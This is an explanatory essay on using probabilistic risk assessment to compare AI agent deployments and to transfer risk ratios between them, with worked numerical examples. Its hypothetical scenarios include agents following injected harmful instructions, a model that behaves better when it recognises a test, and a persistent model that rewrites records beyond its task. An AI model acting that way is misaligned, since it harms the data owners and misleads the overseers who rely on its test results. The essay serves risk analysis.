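# Comparing the Risks of AI Deployments with Probabilistic Risk Assessment

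## How probabilistic risk assessment works and what it compares

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a complex system will cause harm and how severe that harm will be. Analysts list the chains of failures that could end in harm, estimate how often each chain will occur, and add up the results. The method grew out of nuclear and aerospace engineering in the mid-twentieth century, and the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was its first large-scale application. Researchers have recently begun to adapt it to AI.

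One practical question about that adaptation is whether a company can reuse an assessment. Suppose a company has assessed one AI deployment, meaning an AI model together with its tools, permissions, safeguards, users and setting. It now wants to launch a second deployment on the same model without paying for the whole analysis again. The assessed deployment is the reference deployment, and the new one is the target deployment. Whether any of the result carries over depends on what sort of result a PRA produces.

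### Three questions

The usual definition of risk in this field comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981). In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, they held that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers form a table in which each row lists a scenario s, its probability p and its consequence x. The risk is the whole table, the set of triplets (s, p, x).

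Risk is also commonly defined as probability multiplied by consequence. Kaplan and Garrick thought this shorter definition misleading, because a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance can have the same product. They preferred a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. Paté-Cornell (2025) similarly argues in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that an average loss is not enough for decision-makers who worry most about the extremes.

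Kaplan and Garrick also separated risk from hazard. The ocean is the same hazard whether one crosses it in a rowboat or in the liner Queen Elizabeth, but the risk depends on the vessel. In an AI deployment, the model is roughly analogous to the ocean. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 specialists, treats a model's capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves. It assesses the whole AI system, including its tools, its interfaces and the software scaffolding around the model. On this view, a PRA can only assess the safety of a model in a particular setting, with particular people checking its work, and not the safety of the model by itself.

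### From an initiating event to a yearly rate

In an invented example, deployment A is a customer-support agent, an AI model that can act through software tools, with write access to a company's database. The analysts first define the end state, the outcome they care about, which here is a harmful change to customers' records. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for Offshore Applications* (Cross and Youngblood, 2018), a draft guide for drilling facilities, puts this step first because it determines which events and safeguards the analysis has to include. If the end state were a leak of private data, the analysts would need to consider the agent's read access, and its write access would hardly matter.

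The next step is to identify the initiating events, the first departures from normal operation. Cross and Youngblood define an initiating event as a disturbance that requires some response from the crew or the equipment, and analysts can group disturbances that require the same response. For example, a harmful instruction might reach the agent in a customer's message or in an attached document. If the same safeguards protect against both, analysts can put them in one group. Suppose harmful instructions of this kind arrive 200 times a year.

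An event tree runs forward from there, with a fork wherever a safeguard can work or fail. Deployment A has three forks. The model follows a harmful instruction with probability 0.02, so on average it ignores 196 of the 200 and acts on 4. The permission check, which should stop the agent from writing where it has no business, fails with probability 0.05; it blocks 3.8 of those 4 attempts and lets 0.2 through. A human reviewer then misses the error with probability 0.1. The branch on which everything fails gives

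200 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.02 harmful events a year,

or one every fifty years on average. Such a path, from an initiating event through a particular set of safeguard failures to the harm, is an accident sequence. Trees for reactors have the same shape. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *PRA Nuclear Power Safety* has an illustration in which a reactor loses its normal supply of feedwater and five other systems must all fail before the core suffers damage. The five failure probabilities are 0.95, 0.26, 0.12, 0.32 and 0.28, and their product is about 0.003.

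Each probability in the multiplication is conditional on the failures before it. Paté-Cornell states the rule that the probability of two events together is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. So the reviewer's 0.1 must be the probability of a miss given that the model has followed the instruction and the permission check has let the write through. Reviewers may be less careful because they know a check comes before them. The agent may also attach a fluent justification to every write, including the bad ones. If either effect raises that probability to 0.5, A's rate becomes 0.1 a year, five times the first answer.

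Cross and Youngblood describe a physical version of this mistake, in which heat raises the pressure on a component and weakens it at the same time. An analyst who treats load and strength as independent will underestimate the probability of failure. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models assume independence, and the assumption is rarely justified. Checking it is laborious, since ten inputs make forty-five pairs. Engineers call the failure of several components from one shared cause a common-cause failure.

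### Inside a single probability

Analysts derive the 0.05 for the permission check with a fault tree. A fault tree starts from a failure and works back to its causes through AND and OR gates, whereas an event tree runs forward from a disturbance. Suppose the check fails if an administrator has given the agent too broad a role, which has probability 0.03. It also fails if the list of protected tables is out of date (0.1) and someone has switched off the second check against the live database (0.2). The AND gate multiplies the last two probabilities, 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The OR gate adds the result to the first, 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05, minus 0.0006 for cases where the check fails both ways at once.

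A minimal cut set is a combination of basic failures that causes the top failure, but would not if any one of them were removed. In this tree, one minimal cut set is the broad role alone, and the other is the stale list together with the disabled second check. Once the analysts join the fault tree to the event tree, they can split A's 0.02 events a year between the two routes: 200 × 0.02 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.012 through the broad role, and 200 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.008 through the stale list. This split may be more useful than the total to anyone running the deployment. The broad role is a single administrative slip that defeats the whole permission check, and correcting it would remove 60% of the risk.

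### Where the numbers come from

Paté-Cornell lists the sources of evidence: records from the system itself, records of similar parts elsewhere, tests, engineering models and expert opinion. The designers of the first nuclear power plants had no operating history to work from, so their best evidence came from the similar but not identical reactors in early US Navy submarines.

Kaplan and Garrick gave a formal rule for this kind of borrowing. To estimate how often a turbine trips at one plant, they combined general engineering knowledge and the record of similar plants into a prior distribution, which describes what the analyst believes before looking at the plant itself. They then used Bayes' theorem to update this distribution with the plant's own record.

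Analysts can do the same with AI deployments, but the result depends on how similar they take the deployments to be. Suppose testers send 100 harmful instructions to each of two deployments, and the model follows 2 of them in the first and 6 in the second. An analyst who gives the first set of tests full weight as evidence about the second deployment estimates a rate of 8 in 200, or 0.04. One who gives those tests a tenth of their weight estimates about 0.056. Kaplan and Garrick mention a two-stage procedure for judging similarity from data, in which analysts first estimate how widely the rate varies from plant to plant and then use that spread as the prior for the plant in question. Borrowing from a similar system is therefore an established part of PRA, but it provides only a starting estimate, which the new system's own record can overrule.

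### Adding up, and what the list leaves out

The final sum includes all accident sequences. Suppose the model also misreads legitimate requests and, 0.3 times a year, drafts an incorrect write that its permissions allow. The permission check won't stop these writes, so only the reviewer can catch them. They add 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 harmful events a year, bringing A's total to 0.05. An analyst who considered only malicious instructions would miss more than half the risk.

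Critics of the Reactor Safety Study objected that the list of things that can go wrong is endless, while any analysis has to stop somewhere. Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding a row for "other" scenarios to the list and estimating its frequency as for any other row, using the evidence that no such scenario has happened so far. This works tolerably for an industry with many years of operation, but a new AI deployment has too short a record to narrow the estimate much. After one year without an unforeseen type of failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of such failures is still three a year. Lowering that bound to 0.02 a year would take about 150 years without one.

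Jackson and colleagues think classical PRA is a poor fit for large language models without significant adaptation, partly because it assumes that analysts can broadly specify the failure modes in advance. That is hard to do for a system that works in open-ended settings and whose logic is opaque. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) also lists AI systems' adaptability to new contexts and their inscrutability among the obstacles. The rest of the example uses the figure of 0.02 and leaves out the misread requests except where it mentions them by name.

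### A second deployment on the same model

Deployment B uses the same model and receives the same 200 harmful instructions a year. Its permission check is weaker, and no human reviews its writes.

| | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions a year | 200 | 200 |
| Probability that the model follows one | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Probability that the permission check fails | 0.05 | 0.2 |
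| Probability that human review misses the error | 0.1 | 1 (no review) |
| Harmful events a year | 0.02 | 0.8 |

B's rate is 40 times A's. The weaker check raises it by a factor of 4 and the missing reviewer by a factor of 10, while the model contributes nothing to the difference.

The figures of 0.02 and 0.8 are absolute risks, the expected frequency of a stated harm per year or per unit of use. The figure of 40 is a relative risk, one option's risk divided by another's for the same harm and the same unit of use. Changing the harm or the unit can change the ratio. If B served a quieter department and received only 20 harmful instructions a year, it would cause 0.08 harmful events a year, four times A's rate, but it would still be 40 times as risky per instruction.

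The harm has to match as well. Suppose an error in A corrupts 10,000 records and an error in B only 100. A then loses 200 records a year on average and B loses 80, so A ranks as riskier even though B has errors more often. Kaplan and Garrick warned of a similar problem, using two designs with different risk curves, neither of them clearly larger. Analysts can force an order by reducing each curve to one number, but this discards most of the information in it.

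A ratio is also not enough to decide whether to launch a system. Forty times a negligible risk may still be negligible, and if A's risk is already intolerable, it hardly matters that B's is worse. For Kaplan and Garrick, even an absolute figure is not enough, because people should accept a risk only in return for some benefit they cannot get more safely. Companies and regulators still set limits, and checking a risk against a limit requires an absolute figure. Cross and Youngblood concede that it is generally impossible to prove that the risk of a complex real-world system is below a given threshold. They recommend supporting the figure with a documented safety case and a commitment to keep analysing operating experience, including near misses.

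### Randomness and ignorance

A rate such as 0.8 events a year involves two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is the randomness in when events happen, which remains even if an analyst knows the rate exactly. If events arrive independently at a steady rate, B will have no events in about 45% of years, and A will have none in about 98%. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about the rate itself. Paté-Cornell explains the difference with a die. Nobody can predict the next throw of a fair die, but if the die may be loaded, nobody knows the odds either.

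B's incident-free first year is at most weak evidence that the assessment was too pessimistic, because it could easily have been luck. Further testing can reduce only the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

More data reduces some of this uncertainty much faster than the rest. Ten thousand test instructions would estimate a follow rate of 0.02 to within about 0.003, and testers can send that many to a model cheaply, though the estimate applies only to instructions like those tested. The reviewer's miss rate is harder to measure because it requires real people who don't know they are being tested. Reactor analysts faced a harder problem still. In its 1985 report *Probabilistic risk assessment*, the US General Accounting Office expected large unknowns to persist in reactor PRAs because there were so few actual accidents to learn from.

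Kaplan and Garrick used separate words for the two kinds of doubt. "Frequency" is how often an event would occur over many repetitions, and "probability" is how confident the analyst is. A full PRA therefore puts a probability distribution over each frequency, which supports statements such as "we are 90% confident that harm of this size occurs no more than so many times a year". To produce this distribution, analysts commonly draw a value for each uncertain input from that input's own distribution, run the multiplication, and repeat this thousands of times.

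### Why analysts often trust the ratio more

Kaplan and Garrick report that analysts introduced relative risk to compare two designs when they had little confidence in the calculated risk of either one. Kaplan and Garrick found the notion awkward and wanted to compare the two designs' full families of curves instead.

The two-agent example suggests that they gave the ratio too little credit. Suppose nobody knows the model's follow rate to within a factor of ten, so that it could lie anywhere from 0.002 to 0.2. A's risk then lies between 0.002 and 0.2 events a year, and B's between 0.08 and 8. The ranges overlap. Someone who looked at them side by side might well conclude that A could turn out to be the riskier deployment. On the assumptions of the example it cannot, because the same unknown follow rate multiplies both results and drops out when one divides them:

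(200 × *m* × 0.2 × 1) ÷ (200 × *m* × 0.05 × 0.1) = 40, whatever the follow rate *m*.

The 200 also cancels out, so an analyst can badly misjudge how often attackers write to the company and still be right about which agent is safer and by how much.

This only works for factors that the two deployments share. The reviewer exists only in A, and if the reviewer's miss rate could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.5, the ratio could be anywhere from 200 down to 8. A comparison therefore depends on evidence about whatever differs between the two options, and those may not be the parts the company has studied best.

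Shared errors also don't cancel when they add to the totals instead of multiplying them. Including the misread requests from earlier, which occur 0.3 times a year in both deployments, brings A's total to 0.05 and B's to 1.1, because A's reviewer catches most of them and B has no reviewer. The ratio of B's total to A's falls from 40 to 22. Kaplan and Garrick fairly observed that an incomplete list of scenarios doesn't favor one option over another, because every option's list is incomplete. Missing scenarios can still distort the estimated size of the gap between options.

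So the trust is reasonable when both sides share the uncertain factors, but I would not extend it much further.

### A against B, and a change within A

People often confuse two kinds of comparison. The first is between deployment A and deployment B. The second is between A as it is and A after a change, such as removing the human reviewer, which would raise A's rate of harmful events from 0.02 to 0.2 a year. Both use the same arithmetic and produce a ratio.

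Nuclear regulation has long relied on comparing a plant's risk before and after a change. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft guidance, as described in NRC (1997), combined this comparison with an absolute threshold, a baseline core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Core damage frequency is the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that severely damage the nuclear fuel. The owners of a plant above that threshold could propose only changes that kept its risk the same or lowered it. The plant's location, crew and most of its equipment are the same before and after such a change, so one team can run the same risk model twice with a few inputs altered.

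Results from two separate assessments may not be comparable. The General Accounting Office's *Response to Specific Questions on the Indian Point Probabilistic Safety Study* (1983) reviewed a PRA of the Indian Point reactors near New York City that many analysts considered state of the art. It found the same fundamental problems as in all PRAs, uncertainty and incomparability. Two teams may draw the boundary of the system differently or disagree about what counts as one event, and the ratio of their results will then partly reflect these differences in method.

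In comparing A with B, the company with two support agents got its figure of 40 by assuming that B receives the same 200 harmful instructions a year and that the model follows them at the same rate. That would usually be a safe assumption for a change within A, but B has its own users and its own written instructions to the model, so both numbers could differ. If the model in B follows 6% of harmful instructions instead of 2%, B's rate is 2.4 a year and the ratio is 120.

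## When a relative risk carries over to another deployment

Suppose the company with the two customer-support agents plans to replace the model both agents run on. In tests, the new model follows 1% of harmful instructions, half the old model's rate. The analysts put the new rate into deployment A's assessment and divide the new total risk by the old. They want to apply the same ratio to deployment B instead of doing a second analysis.

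### The algebra of a ratio

A deployment's total risk R is the sum of the yearly rates of its accident sequences:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

A change to the deployment multiplies each rate by some factor k, which is 1 for any sequence that the change leaves alone. It may also add new sequences, with a combined rate of *a*. Dividing the new total by the old one gives

R′ ÷ R = k₁(r₁/R) + k₂(r₂/R) + … + kₙ(rₙ/R) + *a*/R

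Each fraction r/R is the share of the old risk that came from one sequence, and the shares add up to 1. Apart from the last term, the ratio is an average of the factors k, weighted by those shares.

We can see the effect of the shares by adding a second accident sequence, unrelated to the model, to each deployment. In this sequence, an outsider steals an administrator's password and alters the records directly, 0.01 times a year in both A and B.

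| Harmful events a year | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions, old model | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Credential theft | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total, old model | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Total, new model | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Ratio of new to old | 0.67 | 0.51 |

In both deployments, the new model halves the frequency of one sequence and leaves the other unchanged. The ratios differ because credential theft makes up a third of A's risk but only about 1% of B's. If the company applied A's ratio to B, it would predict 0.54 events a year, about a third too many. Applying B's ratio to A would be worse for safety because it underestimates the risk, predicting 0.015 events a year instead of the correct 0.02.

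A ratio carries over exactly if the change multiplies the rate of every sequence by the same factor, whatever the sequences' shares of the total, or if the shares and the factors are the same in both deployments. If the change adds sequences, their combined rate must also be the same fraction of the old total in both deployments. The two deployments don't need the same absolute risk. A deployment with ten times A's rate on both sequences would still have a ratio of 0.67.

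The direction of an effect carries over more easily than its size. A weighted average can't lie outside the range of the numbers it averages, so with factors of 0.5 and 1 the ratio must fall between 0.5 and 1, whatever the shares. A company that doesn't know B's shares can still conclude that the new model won't raise the risk from these two sequences. This inference fails when a change lowers the risk from one sequence and raises it from another. If the new model also doubled the rate of credential theft, say by repeating passwords in its replies, A's risk would stay at 0.03 while B's fell to 0.42.

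A relative risk also fails to carry over when the change adds a sequence. Suppose the new model is more persistent than the old one and sometimes rewrites records it wasn't asked to change when a legitimate job stalls. A's permissions block these writes, but B's wider permissions let them through 0.5 times a year. B's total with the new model is then 0.91 and the ratio is 1.12, so the new model is safer than the old one in A but riskier in B. An assessment of A may not reveal this reversal, even if all its numbers are correct.

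### Ratios, differences and the epidemiologists

Doctors have the same problem when they apply the result of a clinical trial to a patient who is sicker or healthier than the people in the trial. Writers of medical guidelines usually assume that the relative effect is the same at low, moderate and high baseline risk, as *Variability of relative treatment effect among populations* (Murad, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes. Epidemiologists disagree about whether this assumption is sensible, and some would rather carry over the risk difference (the risk with the treatment minus the risk without it).

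*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from blood-pressure treatment. Without treatment, patients with a mild baseline risk had about 15 strokes per 1,000 people over five years, and patients with a moderate baseline risk had about 200. Treatment multiplied the risk by 0.6 in both groups, so the risk difference was 6 strokes per 1,000 in the first group and 80 in the second. A doctor who applied one group's risk difference to the other would have been wrong by a factor of about 13.

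The two agents behave the same way. The new model prevents 0.01 events a year in A and 0.4 in B (excluding the added sequence). If the company subtracted B's 0.4 from A's original 0.03, it would get a negative rate.

Colnet and colleagues, however, favor the risk difference. They prove that, among measures whose population value is a weighted average of the subgroup values, only the difference can separate a treatment's effect from the baseline risk in general. To carry a difference over to another population, an analyst has to adjust only for factors that modify the effect, while a ratio may also require adjustment for every factor that predicts the outcome. But for yes-or-no outcomes such as a stroke, the proof covers only some baseline risks, and they accept that the ratio separates effect from baseline in special cases, including their own example. A PRA consists largely of such cases,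 because a safeguard stops a fraction of whatever reaches it and so multiplies the risk in its own accident sequence by the fraction it lets through.

*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) seems to offer the most useful answer for risk analysts. It revives a 1958 argument by the biostatistician Mindel Sheps that the right measure depends on whether a change removes risk or adds it. The paper carries over the ordinary risk ratio when the change removes risk, and the survival ratio when it adds risk. The survival ratio is the probability of avoiding the harm with the change divided by the probability of avoiding it without the change. For rare harms, carrying over the survival ratio is nearly the same as carrying over the difference in risk.

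They reason from how penicillin works. It prevents rheumatic fever by killing susceptible bacteria, so it removes a fraction of the cases that would have occurred. It also causes anaphylaxis in people who are allergic to it, and the number of such people has little to do with how often the group suffers anaphylaxis from other causes. The drug therefore adds roughly the same number of cases whether the background rate is low or high.

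The choice of ratio can change the predicted risk a great deal. A study in Israel reported that a Covid-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, by 3.2. A doctor who applies that ratio to a patient with a baseline risk of 1% predicts 3.2%. Huitfeldt and colleagues convert the same result into a survival ratio of 0.999973, which puts the patient's risk at about 1.003%. They admit that their argument needs strong assumptions, in particular that the treatment doesn't cause the harm in some people while preventing it in others, and that susceptibility to the treatment is unrelated to baseline risk.

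*Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* warns that even a small amount of treatment-related harm can make the net relative reduction vary between risk groups. The same applies to the new model in B, because it halves the risk from one sequence and adds another sequence. A third deployment, C, has B's permissions and the same legitimate workload, but only 20 harmful instructions a year. Its risk with the old model is 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.09. B's overall ratio of 1.12 predicts 0.10 with the new model. Halving the instruction sequence and adding 0.5 for the new sequence gives 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.55, more than five times the prediction. PRA has an advantage over a clinical trial here because the analysts already have the list of sequences and can see which ones a change shrinks and which ones it adds, so they don't need to pick one measure for the total.

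Researchers also disagree about the odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* (Doi et al., 2022) claims that the odds ratio is independent of baseline risk, that the risk ratio isn't, and that researchers should use the odds ratio and convert it to a risk ratio only for interpretation. The claim has some merit when baseline risk is high, because a risk ratio can never exceed one divided by the baseline risk (*The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios*). A failure with probability 0.1, for example, can't become forty times as likely.

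Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021) reply in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"* that Doi's group argues in a circle, by assuming a model in which the odds ratio is constant and then finding it constant. They checked how the odds ratio and the relative risk moved with baseline risk in 20,198 meta-analyses from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, and concluded that neither measure is universally portable. Xiao and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument. The choice between the two measures would matter for an agent that fails at 45% of its tasks, but it hardly matters for rare harms. If a change doubles a risk from 0.001 to 0.002, the relative risk is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.002.

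Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, reanalysed 64,929 Cochrane meta-analyses and measured the share of variation between studies that sampling error didn't explain. That share was larger for risk differences than for ratios in about 40% of the meta-analyses, and smaller in 10 to 15%. The usual measure of this variation is unreliable when studies are few or events are rare, and Zhao and colleagues present the result only as supporting evidence. The result still makes the ratio the better default for medicine, but no comparable collection of studies exists for AI deployments.

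*Assessing and presenting summaries of evidence in Cochrane Reviews* recommends taking the baseline risk from good observational studies of ordinary patients, because the patients in trials are often unrepresentative. This practice seems worth copying directly. The company would take the effect of the new model from A's assessment and the baseline from B's own logs.

### A license to transfer a result

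In *External Validity*, the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim (2014) define transportability as a license to transfer a causal effect, learned from experiments in one population, to another population where researchers can only observe. They complain that the older literature consists mostly of lists of "threats", or things that might go wrong, and that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

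In their main example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can take the age-specific effects from Los Angeles and average them using New York's age distribution. In symbols,

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

where x is the treatment, y the outcome and z the age group. The "do" marks something the experimenter imposes, the asterisk marks New York, and the sum runs over all ages.

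The same formula works for the agents. Suppose 80% of the harmful instructions in A arrive in customers' messages and 20% in attached documents. The old model follows 2% of both kinds. The new one follows 0.5% of those in messages and 3% of those in documents, so its overall rate in A is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 3% = 1%, the halving that the company measured. In B, 20% arrive in messages and 80% in documents, so the new model's rate is 0.2 × 0.5% + 0.8 × 3% = 2.5%. This is worse than the old model's 2%, even though the new model follows each kind of instruction at the same rate in both deployments.

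Demographers have long used this kind of reweighting, and Pearl and Bareinboim add a way to tell when it is right. In a second example, the researchers have recorded people's language skills instead of their age. New Yorkers may differ in skill because they are older, or only because they learn languages younger. The recorded data can look the same in both cases, but the Los Angeles result needs adjusting only in the first.

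An AI company could easily run into this if its logs record only the length of each input and inputs in B are longer. The analysts should reweight if the inputs are longer because B receives more documents, but reweighting by length would introduce an error if B's customers just write longer messages. The analysts can't tell which is the case from the lengths alone.

Pearl and Bareinboim keep track of such things with a selection diagram, which shows what causes what and marks every mechanism that might differ between the two populations. Leaving a mechanism unmarked means assuming it is the same in both. A set of rules then determines whether the desired effect can be computed from the experiment and observations of the target, and by what formula. If every mechanism is marked, the experiment doesn't help to compute the effect. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental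 Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) turns these rules into a general procedure.

Analysts have to work out for themselves where the markers belong, and Pearl and Bareinboim concede that this takes more knowledge than drawing an ordinary causal diagram. Even when two deployments use the same model, the model itself may need a marker. If its written instructions differ between A and B, its response to the same message may differ too, and the analyst then has to mark the mechanism that the company hoped to assess only once.

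### What has to be true of the two agents

A's ratio holds in B only if the two deployments have the same accident sequences. This assumption failed when the persistent model rewrote records in B, because the two deployments had different permissions. A new tool, a link to another database or a second agent that reads the first one's output could also make the sequences differ. This is probably the most dangerous assumption to get wrong, because the reference deployment's assessment won't include a sequence that is impossible there.

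The two deployments must have comparable operational profiles, meaning the mix of tasks, inputs, users and conditions. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) borrows the term "operational design domain" from automated driving for the conditions in which a system is meant to work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. She concludes that a general-purpose model needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use. That rule is sound when a model moves from customer support to medicine, but it seems too strict for two support agents, where analysts can measure the mix of inputs and reweight the result, as they did with messages and documents.

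The safeguards must also be equally strong in both deployments. A permission check that the change doesn't affect multiplies the old and new rates of its sequence by the same factor, so its strength doesn't alter the ratio within that sequence. But it does alter the sequence's share of the total risk. If A's permission check failed a tenth as often, the instruction sequence would shrink to 0.002 events a year, credential theft would dominate, and the ratio would be 0.011 ÷ 0.012 = 0.92. A better model therefore reduces total risk by a smaller proportion when the other safeguards against the same sequence are stronger.

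A change can also alter how well a safeguard works. For example, the new model might ignore all the crude instructions and follow only the well-disguised ones, whose results look plausible to a human reviewer. If that raises the reviewer's miss rate from 0.1 to 0.2, A's instruction sequence occurs 200 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.02 times a year, the same as before. B has no reviewer, so it gets the full benefit of the new model. A company that had assessed B first would wrongly expect A to improve too.

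As in any comparison of risks, the harm and the unit of use must match. A change to the model can also alter how much the company uses it. Suppose the new model works faster, so the company sends it twice as many messages, including twice as many harmful instructions. The risk per instruction in A's instruction sequence halves, but the risk per year stays the same.

A relative risk carries over only if attackers do not adapt. The count of 200 harmful instructions a year is fixed, but attackers may respond to the new model by rewriting their messages until it follows 2% of them again. They may also move to another deployment. If half of A's attackers switch to B because it has no reviewer, B receives 300 harmful instructions a year and its risk with the new model is 0.61 instead of 0.41. B's ratio rises from 0.51 to 0.75, while A's falls from 0.67 to 0.5.

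The model must not adapt either. One that keeps a memory of past conversations may come to behave differently from its copy in the other deployment, and one that can recognise a test may behave better in the test than in deployment. Pearl and Bareinboim describe a related effect in medicine, where a trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease, drug companies rush to lower cholesterol directly, and the measured relation may then no longer hold. Similarly, if a company trains its model to pass the test behind the 1% figure, the test may no longer predict how the model behaves in deployment.

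Finally, a relative risk carries over only if nothing material has changed since the assessment. Companies update models, edit the written instructions and add tools, sometimes without thinking of the result as a new system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) cites formal work by Littlewood and colleagues on two versions of this problem: a new system replaces an old one in the same environment, or an old system moves to a new environment. Using results from A to justify putting a new model into B involves both changes.

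### Which errors cancel

Analysts often defend a comparison by saying that any errors affect both sides equally. An error cancels out of the ratio if it multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator by the same number. For example, if both agents' logs miss half of the harmful events from each cause, every estimated rate is half the true rate and the ratio is correct.

An error in one sequence doesn't cancel out of the ratio, even when the old and new models share it. Suppose the count of 200 harmful instructions, which is the same for both models, could be wrong by up to a factor of ten either way. That error would scale the risk from the instruction sequence but not the risk from credential theft. A's reported ratio is 0.67, but it would be 0.52 (0.11 ÷ 0.21) if the true count were 2,000 and 0.92 (0.011 ÷ 0.012) if it were 20. In B, where one sequence supplies nearly all the risk,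 the same error moves the ratio only between 0.50 and 0.56. A comparison is more robust when a single sequence dominates, provided that the change between models acts on that sequence.

If the assessment misses a sequence that the change doesn't affect, the true ratio is closer to 1 than the calculated one. If both totals for A leave out 0.05 events a year, the true ratio is 0.07 ÷ 0.08 = 0.88, and the new model is a smaller improvement than the company believes. A gap in the tests has the same effect. If the test set lacks a kind of attack that both models fall for equally often, that attack adds the same amount to both true follow rates.

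Some errors affect only one of the two models' estimates. The old model's follow rate might come from a year of real attacks and the new model's from a week of tests that its developer wrote. Because these rates have different errors, their ratio may be less trustworthy than either rate. Testing the old model again alongside the new one is therefore worthwhile, even if the company already has a follow rate for it.

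### Discounting a result instead of copying it

If some of the assumptions are doubtful, the company can give the reference result less weight, as in the earlier example with two sets of 100 test instructions, and correct it with the target's own record. Suppose a reference deployment has caused 4 harmful events in 200,000 hours of operation, and a similar target has caused 2 in its first 10,000 hours. The raw rates are 2 and 20 events per 100,000 hours.

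If events arrive independently at a steady rate λ, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing *n* events in T hours is proportional to λⁿe^(−λT). The gamma distribution has the same form, so analysts commonly use it to describe their uncertainty about λ. A gamma distribution with parameters *n* and T has a mean of *n*/T, and to update it on new data, analysts just add the new events to *n* and the new hours to T.

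With full pooling, the company counts 6 events in 210,000 hours, or 2.9 per 100,000 hours. To give the reference a tenth of its weight, the company multiplies the reference's events and hours by 0.1. The reference then counts as 0.4 events in 20,000 hours, and the total is 2.4 events in 30,000 hours, or 8 per 100,000 hours. The last column of the table gives the range with a 90% probability of containing the true rate.

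| Weight on the reference | Events | Hours | Rate per 100,000 hours | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full pooling) | 6 | 210,000 | 2.9 | 1.2 to 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 110,000 | 3.6 | 1.2 to 7.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 30,000 | 8 | 1.8 to 18 |
| 0 (local data alone) | 2 | 10,000 | 20 | 3.6 to 47 |

Full pooling gives the narrowest range, but this depends on the assumption that the two deployments have the same rate. That is doubtful given the data, since with a shared rate there would be only about a 3% chance of two or more of the six events falling in the target's 10,000 hours.

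Statisticians call the discounted distribution a power prior because the analyst raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. Here λ⁴e^(−200,000λ) to the power 0.1 is λ^0.4 e^(−20,000λ), so the method is equivalent to multiplying both counts by 0.1. *Power priors for replication studies* describes it as a compromise between ignoring the historical data and fully trusting them. *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials* applies it where researchers cannot recruit enough children and have to rely on earlier results, which is similar to the position of a company with a new deployment.

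*The Influence of Baseline Marijuana Use on Treatment of Cocaine Dependence* gives two reasons to discount old data. The old study may differ from the new one, and a very large old data set may swamp a small new one. Swamping can last a long time. If the target continued at its present rate and reached 20 events in 100,000 hours, full pooling would still put its rate at 8 per 100,000 hours, while giving the old data a tenth of the weight would put it at 17.

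The mathematics gives no reason to prefer a weight of a tenth, and *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior* acknowledges that the weight is important and hard to elicit from experts. *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* describes two approaches. Analysts can repeat the calculation with several fixed weights, as in the table, or treat the weight as unknown and give it a prior. With a single reference and a single target, the data contain little information about the weight, so reporting the table is probably more honest. If the company's limit were 25 events per 100,000 hours, every central estimate in the table would be below it. If the limit were 5, the decision would depend on the weight, and the company would need to justify its choice.

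Giving the reference data a low weight can make the estimate less cautious. If the target had caused no events in its 10,000 hours, full pooling would give 1.9 events per 100,000 hours, but a tenth of the weight would give 1.3, because the lower weight discounts most of the reference's four accidents. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* uses conservative Bayesian inference, which addresses this problem directly. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation reports the least favorable result across every prior distribution consistent with those beliefs.

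Khlaaf would object to using probabilistic risk assessment here at all. She argues that methods built for random hardware failures don't suit software, because software failures are systematic, meaning that a given flaw produces the same failure whenever the triggering conditions occur. The usual defence is that the inputs arrive at random even if the flaw stays the same, so failures still occur at some steady rate. That holds only while the mix of inputs stays the same, and a new group of users or a determined attacker can change the mix suddenly.

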